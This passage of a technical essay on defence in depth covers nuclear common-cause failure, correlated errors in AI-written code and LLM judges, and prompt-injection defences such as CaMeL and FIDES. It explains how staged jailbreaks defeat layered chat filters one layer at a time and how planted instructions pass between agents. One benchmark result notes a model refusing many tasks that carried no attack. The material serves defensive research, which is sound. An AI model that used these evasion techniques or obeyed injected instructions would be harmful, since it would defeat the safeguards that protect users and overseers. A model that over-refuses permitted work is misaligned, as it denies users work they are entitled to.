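A fourth pump of the same kind affects only the second term, which is already tiny, so it cuts the total risk by less than a tenth of one percent. Halving β, for instance by having different crews maintain the pumps, would halve the risk. A fourth pump of a different kind, such as one that runs on steam instead of electricity, would help more. Even if it failed once in 20 demands, five times as often as the others, the group would fail only about once in 20,000 demands, provided that nothing disabled both kinds together.

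The model is crude because it assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that a common cause disables every part in the group, whereas a real one may disable only two of three pumps. Analysts also have to decide which parts are similar enough to form a group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that such uncertainties can lead to overestimates of common-cause failure.

For rare disasters, β is more likely to be too low, because engineers estimate it from past failures, which don't include the effects of a wave larger than any on record. If each of thirteen generators failed independently once in 100 demands, the chance of losing at least twelve together would be below one in 10²². A β of 0.1 would raise it to about one in 1,000, but once water floods the building, the chance is close to one. An analyst therefore has to anticipate the flood and add it to the fault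 tree as a separate event.

The advisory group acknowledged in 1996 that probabilistic methods handle common-cause effects and hazards such as floods poorly. It wanted designers to limit these effects in the first place. Physical separation and strong structures protect redundant systems from a shared hazard, and diversity protects them from a shared mistake in design or maintenance.

### Shared faults in software

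Physically separating redundant channels does not protect them from a software bug they share. A digital protection system reads the plant's sensors and, when necessary, shuts down the reactor or starts emergency cooling. It usually has several redundant channels. If they all run the same program, a combination of readings that triggers a bug in one will trigger it in all of them. For a fault of this kind, β is close to 1. The NRC recognizes that manufacturers have worked hard to make such systems reliable, but holds that remaining faults may still cause common-cause failures.

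One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs, although experiments have cast doubt on how independently such programs fail. Another is a simpler backup of a different kind, such as a gauge and a manual switch that do not rely on the main software.

US policy on these faults dates from 1993. In August 2022 the commission's staff proposed to relax it. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, asked the commissioners to let applicants use estimates of risk to justify their designs, even designs with no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with some edits. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, sets out the four points of the revised policy:

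- The applicant must assess the defence in depth and diversity of the whole plant with the new digital system in place, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- For each common-cause failure that might occur, the applicant must analyse the consequences with realistic calculations, estimates of risk, or both.
- The applicant must show that the plant can prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure adds no significant risk. If the risk is significant and other measures are inadequate, the plant must have a diverse backup.
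- The main control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are unlikely to fail together with the digital system. An applicant may propose something else if the plant is equally safe.

The backup may perform a different function from the system it replaces, such as injecting a liquid that absorbs neutrons when the control rods fail to move. It may be a system of lower official grade if its quality is good enough, and operators may start it by hand if they have time. The controls in the fourth point do not have to be hardwired, so the backup may itself be digital.

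An applicant can now argue that a software fault shared by all channels poses too little risk to need a diverse backup. The argument has some merit, since a second system costs money, needs maintenance and can start up when it should not. But it rests on an estimate of how likely the fault is, and the advisory group listed software reliability among the things that probabilistic methods assess badly. The fourth point partly compensates for this, because an applicant normally has to provide the manual controls regardless of the estimate.

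### What the layers did prevent

The IAEA concluded that defence in depth remains valid but that plants need to apply it better, with more independence, diversity and protection against hazards. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) go further in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, arguing that the accident confirmed the concept's merits. They work for the French nuclear operator EDF, which has an interest in that conclusion. Defence in depth is also hard to prove wrong if its supporters still credit it after a triple meltdown.

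Units 5 and 6 provide better evidence. The only generator on the site that kept supplying power stood in a separate building on higher ground. It powered Unit 6 and, through a cable link that TEPCO had installed years earlier for accident management, Unit 5. Both reactors reached cold shutdown on 20 March. The comparison with Units 1 to 3 is imperfect because Units 5 and 6 had been shut down for some time before the earthquake and gave off much less heat. But they still needed cooling, and the power for it came from the one generator that differed from the rest in both design and location.

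Other layers worked too. The control rods stopped the chain reaction in all three running reactors. Nitrogen kept hydrogen from exploding inside the containments, and pools of water beneath the reactors trapped some of the radioactive material. At four other nuclear plants on the same coast, every operating reactor shut down safely.

In three reactor accidents, the outcome depended on whether a later layer of defence existed and could work without the one that had failed, though three accidents are a small sample. At Three Mile Island the reactor lost its cooling, but the containment held and prevented a release. At Chernobyl in 1986 the operators lost control of the chain reaction in a plant with no containment vessel, and the release was very large. At Fukushima the loss of power disabled both the cooling and the means of protecting the containment.

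Japan set up a new regulator in September 2012. Its rules, in force since 2013, require operators to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards and to guard against losing all safety functions through one cause. Other countries ran "stress tests" of their plants against extreme natural events, and operators added backup sources of power and water. The five levels remain in use, and the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) uses them to judge whether a plant's protection is complete.

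More pumps and generators would not have been enough at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Fire engines were at the plant within hours, but the operators could not lower the reactor pressure or read the gauges. The IAEA therefore asks for instruments that keep working in a severe accident and a simple, reliable way to relieve reactor pressure. Unless the instruments and the relief system have their own power supply, extra pumps will still depend on the same batteries.

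## Experiments on whether layers fail independently

N-version programming, one of the remedies for shared software faults in nuclear plants, has separate teams write the same program. The versions then vote on each answer, so the method works well only if they fail on different inputs. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

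In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

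Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson compared this number with what independence would predict. Let *P* be the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input. If failures are independent, *P* follows from the versions' individual failure rates: it is 1 minus the chance that none fails and minus the chance that exactly one does. Over *T* inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is *TP*. If the observed number is *K*, then

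*z* = (*K* − *TP*) / √(*TP*(1 − *P*))

gives the excess in standard deviations. A value above about 2.6 rejects independence at the 99% confidence level. Knight and Leveson's value was about 100, which corresponds to roughly 126 expected coincident failures, a tenth of the number they observed.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the experiment's development process had not been strict enough. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, and had not called the method useless. A stricter process would probably have left fewer faults, but the experiment was about whether the remaining faults coincide. More testing might even raise the proportion of shared faults, because the faults that survive it tend to be those that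 everyone finds hard to notice.

### Why hard inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that two programs can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others, even if their programmers have no training, tools or habits in common.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write and check software. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the author makes a mistake on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. Suppose that for any given case the two chances are independent. The average chance that a mistake escapes is then

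E[*bt*] = E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here E means the average over all cases. The covariance, Cov, is positive when cases that are hard for the author also tend to be hard for the checker.

For example, suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that the author and the checker each fail independently on 10% of the hard cases and never on an easy one. Each then fails on 1% of all cases, so multiplying their failure rates predicts that both fail on 0.01%. But they both fail on 1% of the hard cases, or 0.1% of all cases, which is ten times the prediction.

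The covariance can also be negative. If every case that is hard for the author is easy for the checker, and vice versa, they never fail together. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that teams which deliberately use different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than if their failures were independent. A designer should therefore look for a layer that is likely to fail on different cases, which a different supplier does not guarantee.

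Ghanem argues that language models make a positive covariance more likely. A model may write a faulty pattern because the pattern is common in its training text, and a related model reviewing the code is then unlikely to flag it. To measure the effect, Ghanem compares how often a checker misses flaws from the model that wrote the code with how often it misses flaws from another source. If it misses 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, the ratio is 3, where independence would give 1. Nobody has yet measured whether models fail together across all three tasks of writing, defending and attacking software, so Ghanem presents this claim as a hypothesis.

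### Programs written by AI agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the million random inputs and the definition of failure. They combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently (*z* = 29). Programs written in different languages, or by different companies' agents, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

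Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. Many programs calculated the larger circle, so for a given radius of 6 they would wrongly report that the points do not fit. Some other failures came from the specification, which leaves unclear how to compare angles very close to a limit. Voting among the versions cannot correct a specification that they all follow, so the specification belongs to the TCB of any N-version system.

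Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs. The groups averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. However, the worst program alone accounts for more than half of the 387. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the effect of one unusually bad program but did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

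The experiment used a single specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For instance, if two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests, one shared failure is expected by chance.

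Even programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance. With five programs voting, the average share of problems solved completely rose from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and for groups from a single model the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or the wording of the prompt. Programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying fault, so counting shared failures can understate how much the programs have in common.

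Language models share errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they usually give the same wrong answer, even if they come from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. If this trend continues, replacing each model in a layered defence with a more capable one will make every layer fail less often, but the layers will share a larger proportion of the failures that remain.

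### Rules and judges on an agent's actions

An agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, so companies often check each action before it runs. One kind of check is a list of rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of the action. Another is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the action and decides whether to allow it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured how often these checks miss the same dangerous actions.

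The study used 1,119 labelled actions. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block, 379 were harmless, and 180 called only for a warning. The rule layer had 174 rules and used no language model. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges, because many descriptions of dangerous actions revealed the correct label.

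Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.1% of the actions, but they missed the same 29, or 5.2%. The rules missed 75 actions, or 13.4%. If their errors were independent of Opus's, both would miss about 1.4%, and they missed the same 7, or 1.3%. Pairing Opus with the rules therefore missed far fewer actions than pairing it with Haiku, although the rules were less accurate than Haiku.

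Yang turns the overlap into a number of equivalent layers. Suppose *n* independent layers each miss a fraction *g* of dangerous actions. Together they miss *P* = *g*ⁿ, so

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

For layers with different miss rates, *g* is their geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their rates. The two calculations are:

- Haiku and Opus: *g* = 0.105 and *P* = 0.052, so *n* = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3 layers.
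- The rules and Opus: *g* = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and *P* = 0.0125, so *n* = −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1 layers.

A value above 2 means that the two layers missed fewer actions together than would be expected if they failed independently. Here the difference is less than one action in 560, so it is probably due to chance. Unlike the beta factor, this measure shows how many layers a company effectively has. The table gives the result for each pair without GPT-5.5.

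| Pair | Shared misses if independent | Actual shared misses | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 |

Using judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek judge paired with any of the other judges formed 1.3 to 1.4 equivalent layers, much like two Claude models. Yang could not determine why judges fail together. Cases that are hard for every judge explain between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on the calculation method.

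GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the dangerous actions to a human for review, so its results depend on whether those actions count as stopped. If a human stops all 47, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of dangerous actions, the lowest rate of any layer. If nobody does, it missed 9.8%, about the same as Haiku and Opus when reviewed actions count as stopped. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice. When reviewed actions count as missed, the four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers.

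A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added. Yang took each possible group of three judges and added either a fourth judge or the rule layer. Under the stricter count, a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 of the dangerous actions that the three had missed, while the rules caught between 17 and 28. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%. The combined system caught no additional actions, because the judges had already caught everything that the new rules stopped.

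### How far the action study reaches

The good result for the rules rests on very few shared misses. The rules and Opus shared only seven, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5 layers. The study found no sign of dependence between the rules and the judges in the main data, but it did not establish independence, because the data did not meet the standard Yang had set in advance for declaring them independent.

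All the main test cases came from Yang's project, which also produced the rules. The project had tuned the rules on 300 of these actions and added more rules after seeing failures among another 630. The remaining 189 actions mostly concerned cloud services and software delivery that the rules did not cover, and here they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. A layer can be completely independent of another layer and still let through half of the dangerous actions that the other misses.

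The number of equivalent layers is also misleading for such a weak layer. Suppose one layer misses 50% of dangerous actions and another misses 5%, all of which the weak layer misses too. The weak layer then adds nothing, yet the formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.158, or about 1.6 layers. Yang therefore reports this minimum, the value when the weaker layer adds nothing, beside each result. It is at most 1.12 for the pairs in the table, so the contrast between rules and judges still holds.

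Yang also tested the checks on 558 risky shell commands collected by another research team. The rules missed 431 of them, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The failures of a rule layer and a judge on these commands were about midway between full overlap and independence. Many of the commands were evidently hard for every kind of check, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

An LLM judge can also change without its user's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call. A company that measures the overlap between its layers may have to repeat the measurement whenever its supplier changes a model.

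The study's most important limitation is that nobody was trying to get past the checks. It used a fixed set of dangerous actions, so the miss rates apply only to that set. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

### The arithmetic of an attacker who learns

Suppose a system has three layers and an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each one, independently of the others. An attempt then has a 1 in a billion chance of passing all three, so an attacker who starts afresh after every refusal needs a billion attempts on average to succeed.

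Suppose the system reveals which layer refused. After about 1,000 tries, the attacker has an input that passes the first layer. If the attacker can keep the part that worked and change only what matters to the second layer, passing that layer takes about 1,000 more tries, and the third takes another 1,000, for a total of about 3,000.

A combination lock works the same way. Three wheels of 1,000 positions each give a billion combinations, but if each wheel clicks at its correct position, a thief can solve the wheels one at a time. Adding wheels to a lock that clicks makes it only slightly harder to open, as the table shows.

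| Layers | Average tries if each starts afresh | Average tries if the attacker keeps what works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 4,000 |

At ten tries a second, a billion tries take more than three years and 3,000 take five minutes. The layers are perfectly independent in both scenarios. A designer who has shown that layers fail independently on a fixed set of cases therefore still does not know how long an attack would take.

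In practice, most attackers will fall somewhere between the two columns, because a change that passes one layer may undo what passed another. Suppose each change made to pass a later layer has a 90% chance of making the text fail each earlier one. The second layer then takes 10,000 tries and the third takes 100,000, which brings the total to 111,000 with the first layer's 1,000. Designers can make an attack take more tries by choosing layers with conflicting requirements, so that text that passes one is unlikely to pass the next.

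### Tests of layered chat safeguards

Researchers from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this kind of attack on a chat system they built with three layers: a filter on the user's request, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and a filter on the answer (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*). Gemma 2, an ordinary language model, worked better as a filter than the several purpose-built filters they tried, once they gave it a few examples.

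The researchers measured how often an attack obtained an answer to questions about weapons capable of catastrophic harm.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Existing attacks, not designed for several layers | 0% |
| Staged attack, developed on one system and used on another without feedback | 33% |
| Staged attack, with information on which layer refused | 71% |

Someone who had tested the system only with existing attacks would have concluded that it was very secure. The staged attack was less effective than an existing one against the model without filters, but it did better overall because it dealt with each layer separately.

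The figures may not carry over to commercial products. The models were probably much smaller than those companies use, and the researchers did not train their filters as extensively as some companies do. But the test also favoured the defenders, because the filters could block 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a system with seven layers protecting Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to mislead. Yang's study cites an earlier version of this work as its closest predecessor, but Alotaibi and Ahmed have since revised it after finding a flaw in how they measured the overlap. They attacked the system with 100 harmful requests in each of three runs, and the attacker knew which defence it faced. A second type of attack used about a thirtieth of the computing effort.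 The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how many of 100 harmless requests the system failed to answer.

| Protection | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual symbols and word fragments | 74% | 24% | 8% |
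| Detector on the model's early internal layers | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Detector on the model's middle internal layers | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Standing instruction to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the request | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Separate guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| The six layers other than the guard model | 57% | not tested | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | not tested | 83% |

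Against the first attack, nearly all the protection came from the guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers. Adding the other six layers reduced the attack's success rate only from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 26% to 83%. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the full system refused 398.

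The low success rate against the guard model also depended on the attack. The second attack got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, though it was much less successful than the first against every other layer. The filter for improbable text stopped every prompt from one older attack and none from the first attack in the table. A success rate against a layer therefore means little unless one knows which attack produced it.

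Testing layers one at a time also made the combination look better than it was. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of the six weaker layers separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six, compared with 57% when they attacked the six layers as one system. One reason may be that some layers alter the request or the model's instructions, which changes what the others evaluate.

Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, showed the same pattern. The six weaker layers together let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. With the guard model added, none of 300 attempts succeeded, but the system also refused every harmless request in both test sets, so it did no better than a system that answers nothing.

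In the revised analysis, no two safeguards failed together detectably more often than two runs of the same attack both succeeded against the unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. This agrees with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, although the study was too small to rule out other shared causes.

### What defenders can do

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that a system not reveal which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look the same and take the same time, since a quick refusal suggests to an attacker that the first filter stopped the request before it reached the model.

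Concealment helps less if the attacker can practise on another system. The 33% success rate came from an attack that the researchers had developed on a different system, where they could see each layer's response. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also advise companies not to build filters from models that anyone can download. Even if companies follow this advice, Kim's and Goel's results suggest that models from different companies share enough errors that practising on one helps against another.

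Providers can also close the accounts of users who trigger many refusals. If a provider closes each account after 30 refusals, an attacker who needs 3,000 tries has to open about 100 accounts. This can be a serious obstacle if each account requires a verified identity or a payment. It is less of an obstacle if the attacker does most of the work on a private copy of the system and needs only a few tries on the real one.

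Companies can update their filters when they discover an attack. In the simple model, if the company replaces one of three filters, the attacker needs 1,000 more tries, which would take less than two minutes at ten tries a second. If account closures slow the attacker to ten tries a day, those tries would take more than three months. Filter updates and account closures are therefore more effective together, provided that the company notices the attack, which may be difficult because a successful attack may leave no refusals.

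Another approach is to stop the attacker from dealing with the layers separately. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that reads an answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the company's previous system judged the two separately. An attacker can no longer disguise the request for one filter and the answer for another, because a single filter sees both. This formally gives up a layer, but it also removes the intermediate success that the calculation of 3,000 tries depends on.

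## CaMeL: keeping the language model out of the trusted computing base

Better filters make an agent obey hostile text less often, but such text remains dangerous because, in most agents, the same language model reads untrusted material and chooses the actions. The user's request, a web page and a stranger's email reach the model as a single stream of text. The markers meant to show who wrote what are part of that stream, so an attacker can imitate them.

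Christodorescu and colleagues say that such an agent has a probabilistic TCB, because its security depends on a component that behaves correctly only with some probability. They contrast it with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a processor from running stored data as instructions. That bit works every time, and a defence built on a bit that usually worked would be worth little. They give three reasons why a model makes a poor TCB:

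- Attackers can seek out its errors, so even a 1% error rate is a weakness.
- Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a rule, as the seL4 team proved that its kernel enforces access rules.
- Attackers can automate the search. A model works internally with continuous quantities, so a program can alter a text little by little, keeping each change that brings the model closer to the wrong decision.

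Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences are impossible when the trusted computing base includes a language model. If they are right, a designer who wants to guarantee a property has to restructure the system so that the property no longer depends on the model.

### A request to send a document

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such an arrangement, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 idea of dividing an agent's work between two models. Suppose a user writes: "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. The notes have its title and his address." One model, the planner, sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program:

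```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planner.
2. It passes the notes and each question to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader's answers become the values of `address` and `title`.
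3. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address, for example, carries a label showing that it came from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe as a Python function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. For email, the policy might require that every recipient is allowed to read the attachment.

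Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to forward every file to a stranger. The line reaches only the reader, which can do nothing except return text. The program contains no step that forwards every file, and the reader cannot add one.

A cleverer attacker replaces Bob's address in the notes with another one. The program runs as planned, but with the wrong value in `address`. Separating the two models does not stop this attack, which is why CaMeL also needs labels and policies. The false address is not among the document's permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses to send the email. It would also refuse to send it to Bob's real address if he did not have access to the document, unless the user confirmed the exception.

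### What the design still trusts

The table applies the misbehaviour test to this system for three properties.

| Component | No document reaches anyone not allowed to read it | The agent takes no step foreign to the request | Bob never gets the wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, and the text it reads | Out | In | In |
| Reader | Out | Out | In |
| Meeting notes | Out | Out | In |
| Interpreter | In | In | In |
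| Mail and file tools | In | In | In |
| Labels and policies | In | Out | Out |

CaMeL enforces the first property even if both of its language models are hostile, because every tool call still has to pass the check. The Bell-LaPadula rules gave the same kind of protection against a text editor written by a spy.

The planner is in the TCB for the second property. If it misunderstands the request, or has a back door from its training, it can write a program that cancels the user's meetings, and the interpreter will run the program unless a policy forbids it. The program also depends on everything in the request, so if the user pastes in a stranger's email, the stranger can influence what the planner writes.

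The design does not check whether the content is true. If the notes name the wrong document and Bob is allowed to read it, he receives it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes an agent that summarizes emails, one of which contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. The model that reads the emails follows the instruction, and the user receives an empty summary without any breach of policy. A stricter policy could require summaries to use only trusted text, but the agent could not then summarize any email from outside.

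### Leaks through the interpreter

The interpreter is a reference monitor, so it has to track every value correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Security researchers have known about the first kind since the 1970s. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change and the interpreter leaves the variable labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

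A hostile planner could deliberately write a harmful program of this kind, though an honest one would seldom do so by accident. This gap in the interpreter therefore puts the planner in the TCB for the first property too.

The second gap is a covert channel. When a policy blocks a program, software outside the interpreter lets the agent try again. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. Nothing tracks the information that leaks over many attempts.

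CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used Lean to prove security theorems about its interpreter. The main theorem is that inputs a program should keep separate cannot affect its visible results, except through whether the program finishes. On a set of banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

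### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a standard test of prompt injection, with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel service. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the original tests while completing a comparable number of tasks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with five models. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four agents under a coordinating agent. They set no policies, so the results measure only the separation of planner and reader. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 runs for each model and arrangement.

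| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low rates without CaMeL should be interpreted cautiously. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, and Flash Lite completed only 28% of the tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks, which do not adapt to the model. A large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested.

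In all the attacks that got through CaMeL, one agent passed a planted instruction to another as part of a user request. In a demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applications to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into a message asking a third agent to send the text to Julie. The third agent's planner treated the whole message as its user request, including the planted instruction, and added the email to its program.

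Each agent's planner had read only what its user wrote, as guaranteed, but the third agent's user was another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely include results in the instructions they send. Their remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction for the planner and a set of values that the planner cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

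### The cost of planning in advance

On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planner has to know the form of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers first had to document every tool. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent read something that showed another step was needed, but it was too late to change the program. In some cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program continued as normal.

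Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that it completes. Requests such as "do whatever is on my to-do list" are the hardest for CaMeL, because nobody can write the program before reading the list. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, on which CaMeL completed none in automated tests.

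FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, recovers some of this flexibility. Its planner works one step at a time and receives trusted results directly. FIDES replaces each untrusted result with a variable name, which the planner can pass to the next tool without receiving the result's contents.

A text's labels depend on the labels of its sources. If the people in set *S*₁ may read one document and those in *S*₂ another, only those in *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ may read a text made from both. An email may go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people who may read its contents. A text is untrusted if any of its sources is, and the planner may not take a consequential action after receiving untrusted text.

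When the next step depends on untrusted text, the planner can ask a second model that has no tools and must choose from a fixed set of answers. For example, it can ask whether any of today's emails requests a meeting. An attacker who controls the emails then controls only a yes or no, which is one bit of what the planner learns. This bit can make the agent create a meeting that the user does not want, but it is too short to carry a new instruction. The limit applies to each answer separately, so twenty such questions would let the attacker choose among about a million (2²⁰) combinations of answers.

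Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the fixed sets of answers. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES allowed none with its policies on, but 21 with them off, because its planner can request a hidden value. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. Its last row gives the percentage of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

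| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Tasks that depend on what the agent reads | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Policies reduce task completion the most in banking and Slack, where over 40% of tasks depend on what the agent reads. Travel results were poor for a different reason, as GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models therefore recover some of the lost tasks, but many of the banking failures were correct refusals, such as when a user asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file.

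The setup also helped keep the number of successful attacks at zero. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every type of data that the benchmark's attacks used, but a company labelling its own data does not know in advance where attacks will come from.

FIDES tracks only the direct movement of data. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, in what order, or when may still infer something about a secret. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything confidential.

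### Trinity and PerMIT

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a design called Trinity. The planner may read untrusted text but can only propose actions from a fixed list, and a gate that contains no language model decides which of them to carry out. The TCB is the software that parses proposals, applies policies, checks labels, operates the tools and keeps the log.

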